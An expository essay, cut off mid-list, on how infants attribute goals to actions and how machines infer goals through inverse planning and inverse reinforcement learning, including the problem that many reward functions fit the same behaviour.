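# Obstacles to giving AI systems a human-like understanding of goals, and the prospects for removing them

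## What do people do when they see a goal in an action?

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting an agent's behaviour in terms of what the agent is trying to bring about. Toddlers can already do it. If an adult drops a marker and reaches for it but can't get it, an 18-month-old will often pick it up and hand it over. The child has seen only a falling marker and an outstretched arm, but acts on the adult getting the marker back, which has not happened yet.

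Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want machines to have this ability because a system meant to help someone has to work out what that person wants, and people rarely explain this in full. Giving machines the ability has proved difficult. The same behaviour fits many goals, and because people are not perfectly rational, their actions are an unreliable guide to what they want. The ways machines represent goals are also narrow compared with the goals people have. Infants are a useful starting point because they show the ability in a simple form before they can talk.

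The marker task is one of ten that Warneken and Tomasello used in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006). They had 24 children aged 18 months watch an unfamiliar man struggle with simple tasks. He bumped into closed cabinet doors while trying to put magazines away. A book slipped off the stack he was building. He groped through a small hole for a spoon, unaware that the box had a flap in its side. Each task had a control version in which much the same thing happened but wasn't a problem for the man. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose or laid the book next to the stack. For each task, 12 children saw the problem and 12 saw the control.

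In six of the ten tasks, the children did the helpful action significantly more often when the man had a problem than when he did not. A child who simply liked picking things up would have fetched the marker in both versions. The other four tasks showed no detectable difference between the versions, so the skill is still uneven at this age. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and 84% of the helping came within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or spoken. The review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that toddlers in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru have since helped in similar experiments, though how often they help varies from place to place.

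A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about, such as having the marker back in hand. A *belief* is what the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly; the man at the box believed that the hole was the only way in. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The *observer* watches the *observed agent* and infers its goal.

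An observer sees only a few of the actions that a policy would produce, such as a man reaching once for a marker. Knowing the goal lets the observer predict others. If the marker rolls under a chair, someone who knows that the man wants it has a fair idea of what he will do, but someone who has noted only that he extends his right arm does not. In *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) define goal attribution in infants as forming an expectation or prediction about the target and nature of someone's ongoing or future action.

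### Three experiments with infants

Babies cannot answer questions, so psychologists time how long they look. In the usual method, habituation, the experimenter repeats an event until the baby gets bored and looks away sooner, then shows two altered versions. Babies tend to look longer at what they find new or unexpected, so the version they look at longer shows which change mattered to them.

The psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998 with infants aged 6 and 9 months:

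- A hand reaches out and grasps one of two toys, say a bear rather than a ball, over and over until the infant's looking time drops.
- The experimenter swaps the positions of the toys.
- The hand then reaches either along a new path to the bear, or along the old path to the ball.

The infants looked longer at the reach for the ball, even though its movement was the more familiar of the two. Apparently they had seen the earlier reaches as aimed at the bear and had paid less attention to where the arm went.

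A second classic design tests whether infants expect agents to be efficient. In Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues' *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), one-year-olds watched a small animated circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger one. The experimenters then took the barrier away. In one test film the small circle went straight across, and in the other it jumped as before. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had just watched it many times. Infants in a control group, who had seen the circle jump when no barrier stood in its way, looked equally long at both films. They seem to have formed no expectation about what the circle would do next, because they had seen no good reason for the jump.

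Efficiency also helps to explain why infants stop showing Woodward's effect if only one toy is present during habituation, even though the agent goes to that toy every time. One explanation was that infants cannot tell which toy the agent will prefer once a second one arrives. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, tested this with a block that took a detour to a single object. A wall made the detour necessary for 16 infants, while another 16 saw the detour without a wall. When a second object appeared, the infants who had seen the wall looked longer if the block switched to it than if the block went to the old object (10.8 seconds against 7.4). The other infants did not (5.1 against 6.0). Neither group knew which object the block preferred, so not knowing the preference cannot be what removes the effect. Repeatedly going to the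 same place is apparently weak evidence of a goal, and infants need some further sign, such as a choice between options or an action that the surroundings justify.

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants also work out how much a goal is worth to someone. Their animated agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused to jump a medium one. For another character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It had therefore accepted and refused equally often for each character, and the jumps all lasted equally long. The agent then stood on flat ground between the two characters and chose one. Infants looked longer when it chose the character for which it had made less effort. In case infants were only tracking how far or how fast the agent moved, Liu and colleagues repeated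 the test with ramps of different steepness. The agent still had to climb higher for one character than for the other, so a third version used trenches of different widths, which the agent crossed with jumps of equal height. Across the three experiments, the 80 infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds at the surprising choice and 21.6 seconds at the other.

Liu and colleagues explain the result by treating an agent as weighing the reward of reaching a goal against the drawbacks of the action, then choosing the action with the greatest net benefit. An observer who assumes this can work backwards from what the agent does to what it values. The agent accepted a medium level of difficulty to reach the triangle but refused the same difficulty for the square, so the triangle must be worth more to it. Researchers call this inverse planning, and it has a mathematical form that machines can use.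 Whether infants think of difficulty as felt effort or as physical force is an open question. Danger can also count as a drawback. *Dangerous Ground*, a later study, varied the depth of trenches while keeping the jumps the same, and found that one-year-olds were sensitive to the danger.

### How solid the evidence is

*Open-Minded, Not Naïve* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2021) reports that Woodward's result has been replicated many times in many laboratories. The barrier test has also been replicated. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (Chuey, Asaba and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 six-month-olds tested in a laboratory with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months who watched at home over video calls. In this version, a low barrier replaced the high one, and the agent either lowered its jump or kept jumping too high. Infants looked longer at the needlessly high jump, both in the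 laboratory (16.3 seconds against 11.4) and at home (19.7 against 14.1). The evidence that infants infer value from effort is weaker. It comes from 80 infants tested by one research group, with effects of a little under half a standard deviation.

A more general worry is that babies may look longer at something merely because it looks different. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 published and unpublished studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They found that perceptual and conceptual novelty each independently affected how long infants looked, so visual difference explains only part of the effect.

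Studies that measure where infants look *before* an action finishes have produced conflicting findings. Cannon and Woodward (2012) reported that 11-month-olds look ahead to the toy that a hand has grasped before, even after the toys have swapped places. Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, repeated the study in several laboratories and could not reproduce this; the infants looked ahead along the hand's old path instead. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, had already found that looking time and predictive gaze can give different results. Perhaps infants can tell afterwards that an action does not fit a goal at an age when they cannot yet use the goal to predict the action as it unfolds. If so, a claim that an infant "understands" a goal needs to specify which of the two the infant can do.

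### Rival accounts of the ability

The Hungarian psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra explain the barrier results by what they call the *teleological stance*. The observer takes an end state to be the goal of an action if the action is an efficient way to reach it given the constraints of the situation. This doesn't require the observer to attribute mental states. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) illustrates the point with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" is a teleological answer, while "It wanted to be on the other side" is mentalistic because it mentions a desire. A machine built on the teleological stance would need a model of the physical scene, an estimate of the effort each action takes, some candidate end states, and a way of computing which actions would be efficient. Ordinary planning software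 could provide all of these, at least in simple scenes.

The stance gives wrong predictions when the person being watched is mistaken about the facts. In the standard test, Max puts his chocolate in one place and does not see someone move it to another, and observers are asked where he will look for it. A pure teleologist predicts that he will look where the chocolate really is. Children under about four give that answer, as Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) describe in *The practical other*, while older children say that he will look in the old place. To predict this correctly, the observer needs a *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about others' beliefs, desires and intentions. Experts disagree about when it develops. Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, review experiments suggesting that infants of 15 and 18 months have some grasp of false beliefs.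 A machine would have to keep a record of what the person believes and update it separately from its own record of what is true.

On a third account, called *simulation*, observers use their own minds as the model. When I hear your stomach growl, I imagine being hungry, notice that I would now head for the cafeteria, and ascribe that intention to you. The discovery of mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it, seemed to supply a mechanism. The "sticky mittens" experiments also seemed to support this account. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet grasp things, normally fail Woodward's test, but they pass after a few minutes of picking up toys with Velcro mittens. A machine that worked by simulation would need a decision process enough like a human's to stand in for it, which would be hard to achieve in a system that has no hunger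 and very different limitations.

The evidence that simulation is *required* is weak, however. Robson and Kuhlmeier point out that infants attribute goals to self-propelled boxes and to movements that no human body could make. In people with apraxia, a disorder of performing learned movements, the ability to carry out an action and the ability to recognise it can be impaired separately. Babies who wear the mittens learn more than how reaching feels, since they also see that touching a toy makes it move.

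Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, offer a different explanation of why three-month-olds fail. In Woodward's set-up the hand always goes to the same toy in the same place, so the person may want the bear or whatever is on the left. Older infants assume the person wants the bear, but younger ones may not yet assume either. Woo and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 117 three-month-olds. When the reaches were ambiguous, the infants looked equally long at both test events, 22.0 seconds each. In further experiments the actor either followed one toy from place to place or kept reaching to one place whatever was there. The infants then learned whether the goal was the toy or the place, and looked longer when the actor broke the pattern. They did not appear to infer a goal when the actor's movements were passive. If this is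 right, infants can attribute goals to reaches before they can reach, and a machine does not need the experience of a human body to start attributing goals either.

Perner and colleagues reject all of the mainstream options in favour of an idea that goes back to Aristotle. On their view, we make sense of an action by finding a good reason for it, and something can only be a reason if the outcome is worth having in some way. They object that Gergely and Csibra's version leaves out value, since it covers whether a route to an end state is efficient but not why anyone would want to get there. Perner and colleagues' account would require the most of a machine, which would need to know what people find worth doing.

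### What the helpful toddler manages at once

In the example of the child and the fallen book, the man could have been trying to drop the book, make a noise, or move the book ten centimetres to the left, among many other things. More film of the same movement would not narrow these down. Knowing that he is after an object would not settle which goal he has either. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, asked whether one-year-olds take a reach for a toy to be directed at that individual toy or at any toy of the same kind. The child picks one goal from a very large set and is usually right, presumably because of expectations about which goals are likely. The first obstacle for machines is how to choose among goals that fit an action equally well.

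The book also ended up in the wrong place. Woodward's hand and Gergely's circle always succeed, so an observer can fairly safely infer the goal from the result. Applied strictly to the helping tasks, the same inference would imply that the man wanted to bump into the cabinet doors. The toddlers treated the bump as a mistake and opened the doors for him. They also lifted the flap for a man who was using the wrong method because he did not know the flap was there. The second obstacle is that recognising such mistakes requires some idea of how people go wrong, which an observer has to form from the same behaviour that is supposed to reveal the goal.

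Finally, the child and the man divide the world into much the same concepts. Both know what a stack is, and that magazines go inside cabinets. An observer that described the scene only as objects at coordinates could represent "this magazine at this point", but would struggle with "put away", which many arrangements satisfy. Shared ideas about what is worthwhile also help. In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) showed 14-month-olds two agents who could take an easy or a laborious route to the same reward. When each agent had to clear its own obstacle, infants looked longer at the laborious choice, as the efficiency principle predicts. When the laborious route let the agents push one big block together, infants instead looked longer if the agents took the easy route separately. An observer that counted only effort would have got the second case wrong. The third obstacle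 is giving machines a vocabulary of goals as rich as the one people share.

### Understanding a goal and adopting it

Warneken and Tomasello distinguish two requirements for helping. The helper has to understand the other person's goal and the obstacle to it, and has to be motivated to help. Infants attribute goals within their first six months but begin to help only in their second year, though some of that delay may reflect limited motor skills.

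It can be hard to tell from behavior which requirement is missing. Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees raised by humans. All three handed over objects that a familiar caretaker was reaching for; one did so nine times when she was reaching and never in the control condition. None helped reliably when the problem was a physical obstacle, a wrong result or a wrong method. Warneken and Tomasello interpret this as the chimpanzees being willing to help but not seeing what was needed, though they allow that children may also just be more motivated to help. Toddlers' motives are disputed too. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* lists concern for the other person's need, a wish to interact and a readiness to comply with requests.

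Perner and colleagues see only a narrow gap between understanding a goal and promoting it. They argue that reasons are public, so once I know that you are hungry and cannot walk, your hunger can be a reason for *me* to go to the cafeteria. This may describe how decent people think, but someone can understand a goal without promoting it. A goalkeeper, for example, works out where a striker means to shoot in order to stop the shot. Software could likewise infer, correctly, that a customer wants to cancel a subscription, and use the inference to make cancelling harder. Better goal inference would make such software more effective but no more helpful, because what it does with the inferred goal depends on its own objective.

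## How does a machine infer a goal from behaviour?

The infants who watched an agent jump some barriers and refuse others seemed to infer what it valued from the effort it accepted. A machine can make the same inference by calculation, but someone first has to specify what the agent could have done and how much effort each option would have taken.

The usual format for this is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has four parts:

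- the states that the world can be in
- the actions available in each state
- the probability that an action leads from one state to another
- the reward or cost of each action in each state

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, use golf to illustrate a Markov decision process. The state includes the hole, the score and the ball's position, and an action is a choice of club and shot. The probabilities describe where the ball may land, which is less certain for harder shots. Every shot has a cost of 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so a golfer's earlier shots matter only through their effect on the score and the ball's position.

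Planning in an MDP means finding the policy with the lowest expected cost or the highest expected reward. A computer can do this by working back from the end. In a maze where every step costs 1, the squares beside the goal have a remaining cost of 1, the squares next to those have a remaining cost of 2, and so on back to the start. The same idea works when outcomes are uncertain:

value of an action = its immediate reward + γ × the average value of the states it may lead to

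The value of a state is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Planning software takes a goal and returns actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, or how probable the goal was before the agent moved. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, or how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

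The likelihood needs an assumption about how goals turn into actions. The simplest is that the agent always takes the cheapest route, but then a single stumble would rule out the agent's true goal for good. Most researchers assume *Boltzmann rationality* instead, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × remaining cost)

The remaining cost is what the agent would still incur to reach the goal if it took that action. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best option. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the best option. Computer scientists also call this formula the *softmax*.

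Suppose an agent is heading for either A or B, and at each step it can go right or left. Moving right leaves 3 units of cost to A and 5 to B, and moving left leaves 5 to A and 3 to B. In a real corridor the costs would change as the agent moved, but only the difference between them affects the result. With β = 0.5, an agent that wants A gives moving right a weight of exp(−1.5), about 0.22, and moving left a weight of exp(−2.5), about 0.08. It therefore goes right with probability 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.08), or about 0.73. An agent that wants B goes right with probability of about 0.27.

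If A and B start out equally probable and β = 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.73 after one step to the right and to 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or about 0.88, after two. With β = 2, it reaches about 0.98 after one step. Each step to the right multiplies the odds on A by exp(2β), which is about 2.7 for β = 0.5 and 55 for β = 2.

The observer's confidence therefore depends on how rational it assumes the agent is, and it can't tell from the steps which β is correct. If the agent acts at β = 0.5 but the observer assumes β = 2, the observer will be 98% sure after one step and correct 73% of the time. The prior matters most when β is low. If A starts with a probability of 0.1, one step to the right raises it to 0.23 with β = 0.5 but to 0.86 with β = 2.

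There are also two ways to interpret β. One is that the agent makes mistakes, and β measures how rarely. The other is that the agent always picks the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that makes an option good or bad for the agent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists reached the same formula from this second assumption. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, the choices look exactly Boltzmann-rational to the observer. A low β could therefore mean that the agent often makes mistakes or that the observer is missing some of its reasons. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because only mistakes call for correction.

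### Do people's judgements fit the formula?

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning against the judgements of adults. In their first experiment, 16 people watched films, 99 in all, of a small circle moving through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, leaving a trail. Three possible goals were marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, and in some films it had a gap the circle could pass through. The instructions described the circles as intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. Each film paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

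Baker and colleagues then compared the average ratings with the output of four models. Three used Bayes' rule and Boltzmann rationality but allowed different kinds of goal. The fourth was a rule of thumb that used only the latest move, included to test whether the more complex models were needed. In a second experiment, 16 new people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete journeys and predicted the alien's route from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

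| Model | What the agent can want | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | one place, throughout | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | one place at a time, with occasional switches | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | a final place, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move | whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

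The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most of the films were easy. If an agent heads straight for something, nearly any method gives the right answer. The films with a gap in the wall were more informative. In some, the circle went round the wall when it could have gone through the gap, then reached a point where its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. The rule of thumb rated the two about equal, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because an agent that wanted B would have used the gap. They were counting the agent's failure to use a route as evidence, which inverse planning does automatically because the gap makes B easier to reach.

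In some of these films the circle then turned towards B, and people immediately judged B to be its goal. The fixed-goal model still rated A more likely, because all the earlier steps counted against B and it had no way to discount them. The changing-goal model matched people's judgements because it gave some probability to a change of goal.

Allowing for changes of goal mattered even more in the second experiment. People often thought the alien had wanted one thing early on and another later, but a model with a single fixed goal has to give the same answer for every point on a path. The subgoal model failed too, because it also assigned one overall goal to the whole path.

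The third experiment tested when people infer an errand from a route. There's little reason to read anything into a colleague's slightly odd route home one evening, but if she passes the same shop every evening, wherever she starts, she probably means to go there. Baker and colleagues showed people up to four of the alien's journeys to a visible goal, then asked whether it would go directly from a new starting place or pass through a particular empty square. As people saw more journeys, they increasingly predicted the detour if every journey had bent through that square for no visible reason. They did not if the wall explained the bend, or if the journeys were direct and shared no midpoint. The effect was stronger when the detours were longer.

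The subgoal model reproduced all of this. Without a subgoal, each step off the shortest route is unlikely, so the longer the detour, the less probable it is. Subgoals must also have a lower prior probability than simple goals, because an observer could explain any path by adding enough of them. The changing-goal model did badly here, even after Baker and colleagues extended it to make such predictions. It treated each detour as a change of goal, so it did not predict that the same detour would happen next time.

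In the first experiment, the best-fitting value of β was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2.0 for the changing-goal model, although the films were the same. A model with only fixed goals has to treat every change of direction as noise, which makes the agent look much more erratic. An observer who considers too few kinds of goal will therefore tend to underestimate how rational people are.

The high correlations support inverse planning as a description of the judgements people make in settings like these experiments. Baker and colleagues controlled for the extra flexibility of the more complex models, and the pattern of errors in the gap films is hard to explain if people look only at the latest move. But no single model matched people's judgements best in every experiment, and the researchers had to find out which kind of goal suited each task. They suggest that people infer this too. In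 support, they calculated how probable each model made the movements in the films, and in every experiment the model that made them most probable also best matched people's judgements. The mazes also removed much of the difficulty of inferring goals in ordinary life. In the first two experiments, viewers knew that they were watching agents with goals and could see all the candidate goals on the screen. The results leave open whether the brain performs anything like inverse planning, and Baker and colleagues say that their models fit both the theory-based and the simulation accounts of how people understand others.

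### From a list of goals to a reward function

A destination is only part of what a driver wants. Two people going to the same airport may take different roads because one hates motorways and the other hates left turns. Researchers represent such trade-offs with a reward function, which gives a numerical score to situations and actions.

In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a programmer supplies the reward function and the software learns by trial and error to score highly. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. Writing a suitable score for scrambling an egg is much harder. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from the behaviour of somebody who can already do the task and infers a reward function that would explain it.

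*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the original version of the method. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. In a known Markov decision process (MDP), the total reward a policy earns is a linear function of the rewards in the individual states. The requirement that the observed policy do at least as well as every alternative can therefore be written as a list of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve. The paper gives one algorithm for small worlds with a separate reward for each state, and another for very large worlds, where the reward is a weighted sum of given features. Both require the complete policy, but a third algorithm needs only a finite set of observed paths.

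But many reward functions pass the test, including one that gives zero to everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert without finding the expert's true reward function. Suppose the reward for driving is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. If the learner matches the expert's average for each feature, it earns the same average reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm works by approximately matching these averages.

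Both methods run into difficulty when the expert is imperfect, because the observed behaviour may then not be the best under any sensible reward function. Researchers addressed this by using probabilities, as inverse planning does. Rawat and Rust credit Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL of 2007 with the first use of the Boltzmann formula for this purpose. It works like the two-goal example above, except that the candidates are whole reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir also found that the widest-margin rule in Ng and Russell's method amounts to an unstated prior that favours reward functions with few non-zero entries.

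#### Maximum-entropy IRL

The best-known probabilistic method comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many probability distributions over routes would match the features of the observed routes. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest *entropy*, meaning the one that is as spread out as the data allow and so adds no preferences of its own. The result is an exponential formula applied to whole paths:

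P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

Applying the Boltzmann formula to whole paths rather than single actions can change the probabilities it gives. For example, a driver might have three equally good routes across town. At the first junction, one road leads all the way to the destination, while the other later splits into two. A model that applies the formula at each junction, using the value of the best route onwards, gives the unbroken road a probability of 50% and the other two routes 25% each. The percentages would be different for the journey home, although the routes are the same. An observer using this model could mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference of the driver's. Ziebart and colleagues' formula, which applies to whole paths, gives each route a probability of one third.

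The program starts by guessing the weights and works out how often drivers with those weights would use each kind of road. If real drivers covered more motorway miles than predicted, for example, it raises the reward for motorway miles. It repeats this until its predictions match the real drivers' behaviour. When each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map, the search cannot get stuck on weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. The original method is biased towards risky behaviour when chance affects outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

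They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The map had more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the program predicted routes for the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for choosing the fastest roads. It matched at least nine tenths of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest roads. The junction-by-junction model came close, with 77.3% and 50.4%. Speed evidently explains most of the drivers' choices, and learning their preferences improves the predictions by a useful but moderate amount.

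Once they had the weights, Ziebart and colleagues could also use Bayes' rule to guess a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. In one example with five possible destinations, a cab was heading west. Driving west would have been a very inefficient way to reach any of the three eastern destinations, so the program gave them low probabilities. The route fitted the two western destinations about equally well, so the program divided the remaining probability between them mainly according to how often drivers went to each.

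The approach has since been applied on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe 2024 work at Google Maps that used 110 million trips to infer route preferences, with a reward function of 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, and they believe it is the largest published application of IRL.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

A simpler approach, *imitation learning*, is to record what people do in each situation and copy it. This requires no theory of what anybody wants. Ng and Russell argued for inferring a reward function instead, partly because it is often a much shorter description of the task than a policy. In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, a policy needs an instruction for every open square, while the goal is a single square.

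The more important reason is that a goal still applies when the world changes. An observer that had only copied the jumping circle would have expected it to jump again after the barrier was gone, but the one-year-olds did not. Economists rely on this when they predict the effects of an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour offers little guide to what people would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish car owners' choices under the high tax to infer what they want, then calculated what they would choose under other rates.

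An experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018), which Rawat and Rust also describe, shows the difference in a simulated robot. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk from demonstrations, and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely. A second method was designed to separate the reward from the conditions in which the demonstrations took place, and an ant trained with that reward learned a new, crawling gait.

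But inferring a reward function that fits the behaviour doesn't guarantee this benefit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that an observer can always score each action by the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Under the Boltzmann assumption, this score reproduces the behaviour, but it contains no more information than a copy of the behaviour. It is good enough for comparing two policies while the consequences of actions stay the same. It can go wrong when they change, which is when a reward function is supposed to be better than a copy.

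Copying would also be a poor way to help, because a toddler who copied the man with the magazines would have walked into the cabinet doors too.

### What every method has to be given

All of these methods need three inputs, and the behaviour alone supplies none of them.

Bayesian inference starts with a set of candidate goals or reward functions. Bayes' rule divides belief only among these candidates, so a goal outside the set can never gain any, however strong the evidence. In the first maze experiment, the candidates were three letters on a screen. For the taxis, they were all possible weightings of 22 features, which did not include the weather or the time of day. Before the analysis, Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of the recorded trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. That was reasonable for a study of routes to a destination, although a driver who circles the block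 looking for passengers also has a goal.

Inferring a goal also requires a behavioural model, which gives the probability of each action for an agent with a given goal. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent always chooses perfectly. Baker and colleagues applied the Boltzmann formula to each step, and Ziebart and colleagues applied an exponential formula to each whole route. In the two-goal example, changing only β raised the inferred probability from 0.73 to 0.98.

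The methods also need a model of the world, since an observer cannot tell whether an action is efficient without knowing what else the agent could have done and where it would have led. For taxis, a street map provides this. Some newer IRL methods learn from recorded changes of state instead of an explicit list of probabilities, but they still need enough records. Planning also takes more computation as the world gets more detailed. Ten quantities with ten possible values each make ten billion states, and many methods must solve the planning problem repeatedly as they compare reward functions.

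Baker and colleagues' models assume that the agent sees the whole maze, so like a pure teleologist they would predict that Max will look for his chocolate where it really is. Inferring beliefs and goals together requires a more general kind of MDP, in which the agent has only partial information. Exact planning in such models generally takes too much computation, so the observer has to approximate.

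## Why does the same behaviour fit many goals?

An observer may be unable to work out an agent's goal even if it knows exactly how the agent's goals turn into actions, has an accurate model of the world, and has watched long enough to know the agent's whole policy. Several reward functions will usually still fit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the agent's reward function *partially identifiable* in such cases, because even unlimited data would not single it out. Rawat and Rust point out that economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices.

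Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*.

### Different rewards, one policy

The extreme case is the reward function that gives zero to everything. It makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour of an agent that always picks a best action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no number of further experiments can rule this function out. A reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else also always fits. Neither function helps predict what the agent will do somewhere new.

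Boltzmann rationality does exclude the zero reward, because an agent with no preferences would choose at random. If an agent goes right 73% of the time, the observer can tell that right is the better option and, if it knows β, by how much. Mistakes are informative in this way. But some ambiguity remains even then, and most of it comes from *potential shaping*:

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

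Here R is the original reward for a step and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The new reward R′ adds a bonus when the agent enters a state with a high potential and subtracts it when the agent leaves.

Suppose a woman can have breakfast at home or walk through a park to a bakery. Toast at home is worth 6 to her, fresh bread is worth 10, and she doesn't care about the walk. Her discount factor is 0.9, and the morning ends when she eats. Now give the park a potential of 10 and everything else a potential of 0:

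| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Eat toast at home | 6 | 6 |
| Walk from home into the park | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in the park | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Go home from the park | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Walk from the park to the bakery and eat | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

Under R, she wants the bread. Under R′, she loves arriving in the park, hates leaving it for home, and gets nothing from the bread. From home, the trip to the bakery is worth 9 under both (0 + 0.9 × 10 under R, and 9 + 0.9 × 0 under R′), which beats the toast. Once she is in the park, going on to the bakery is worth 1 more than waiting a moment, again under both. The other differences in value between her options also match, so even a Boltzmann-rational version of her would make the same mistakes equally often, and watching her for longer would not reveal whether she has R or R′.

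Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that many reward functions can produce the same policy. They assume an agent that balances reward against keeping its choices random, which leads to the same exponential formula. A state's value is the total reward the agent expects from there on. The observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy.

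We can reach the same conclusion by counting. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy determines only 300 of them, because the four probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one per state. The observer can see the woman enter the park, but can't tell how much of her reason is the park and how much is what comes afterwards.

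If the observer sets all the values to zero, the reward for an action is, up to a scale factor, the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, so the reward only restates the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the problem to the model rather than to any one estimation method, so a better algorithm will not remove it.

### What a second environment adds

Some of the ambiguity does not matter. It makes no difference whether someone counts rewards in dollars or cents, or adds the same amount to every state. Amin and Singh give the example of four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, or equally 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. For an agent that always chooses perfectly, both versions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, so there is nothing further to find out. They call this *representational* unidentifiability. (For an agent that makes mistakes, the scale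 of the rewards affects how often it makes them, and is hard to separate from β if β is unknown.)

*Experimental* unidentifiability, on the other hand, arises because the observer has not seen the agent in enough different environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls distinguishes the two explanations. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, which shows roughly how much it values y compared with x.

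An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need surprisingly few experiments. Amin and Singh's procedure assumes that rewards depend only on the state, and it has two stages:

- The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, all in a single experiment. Dropping the losers halves the list each time, until only the best state is left. The same method finds the worst.
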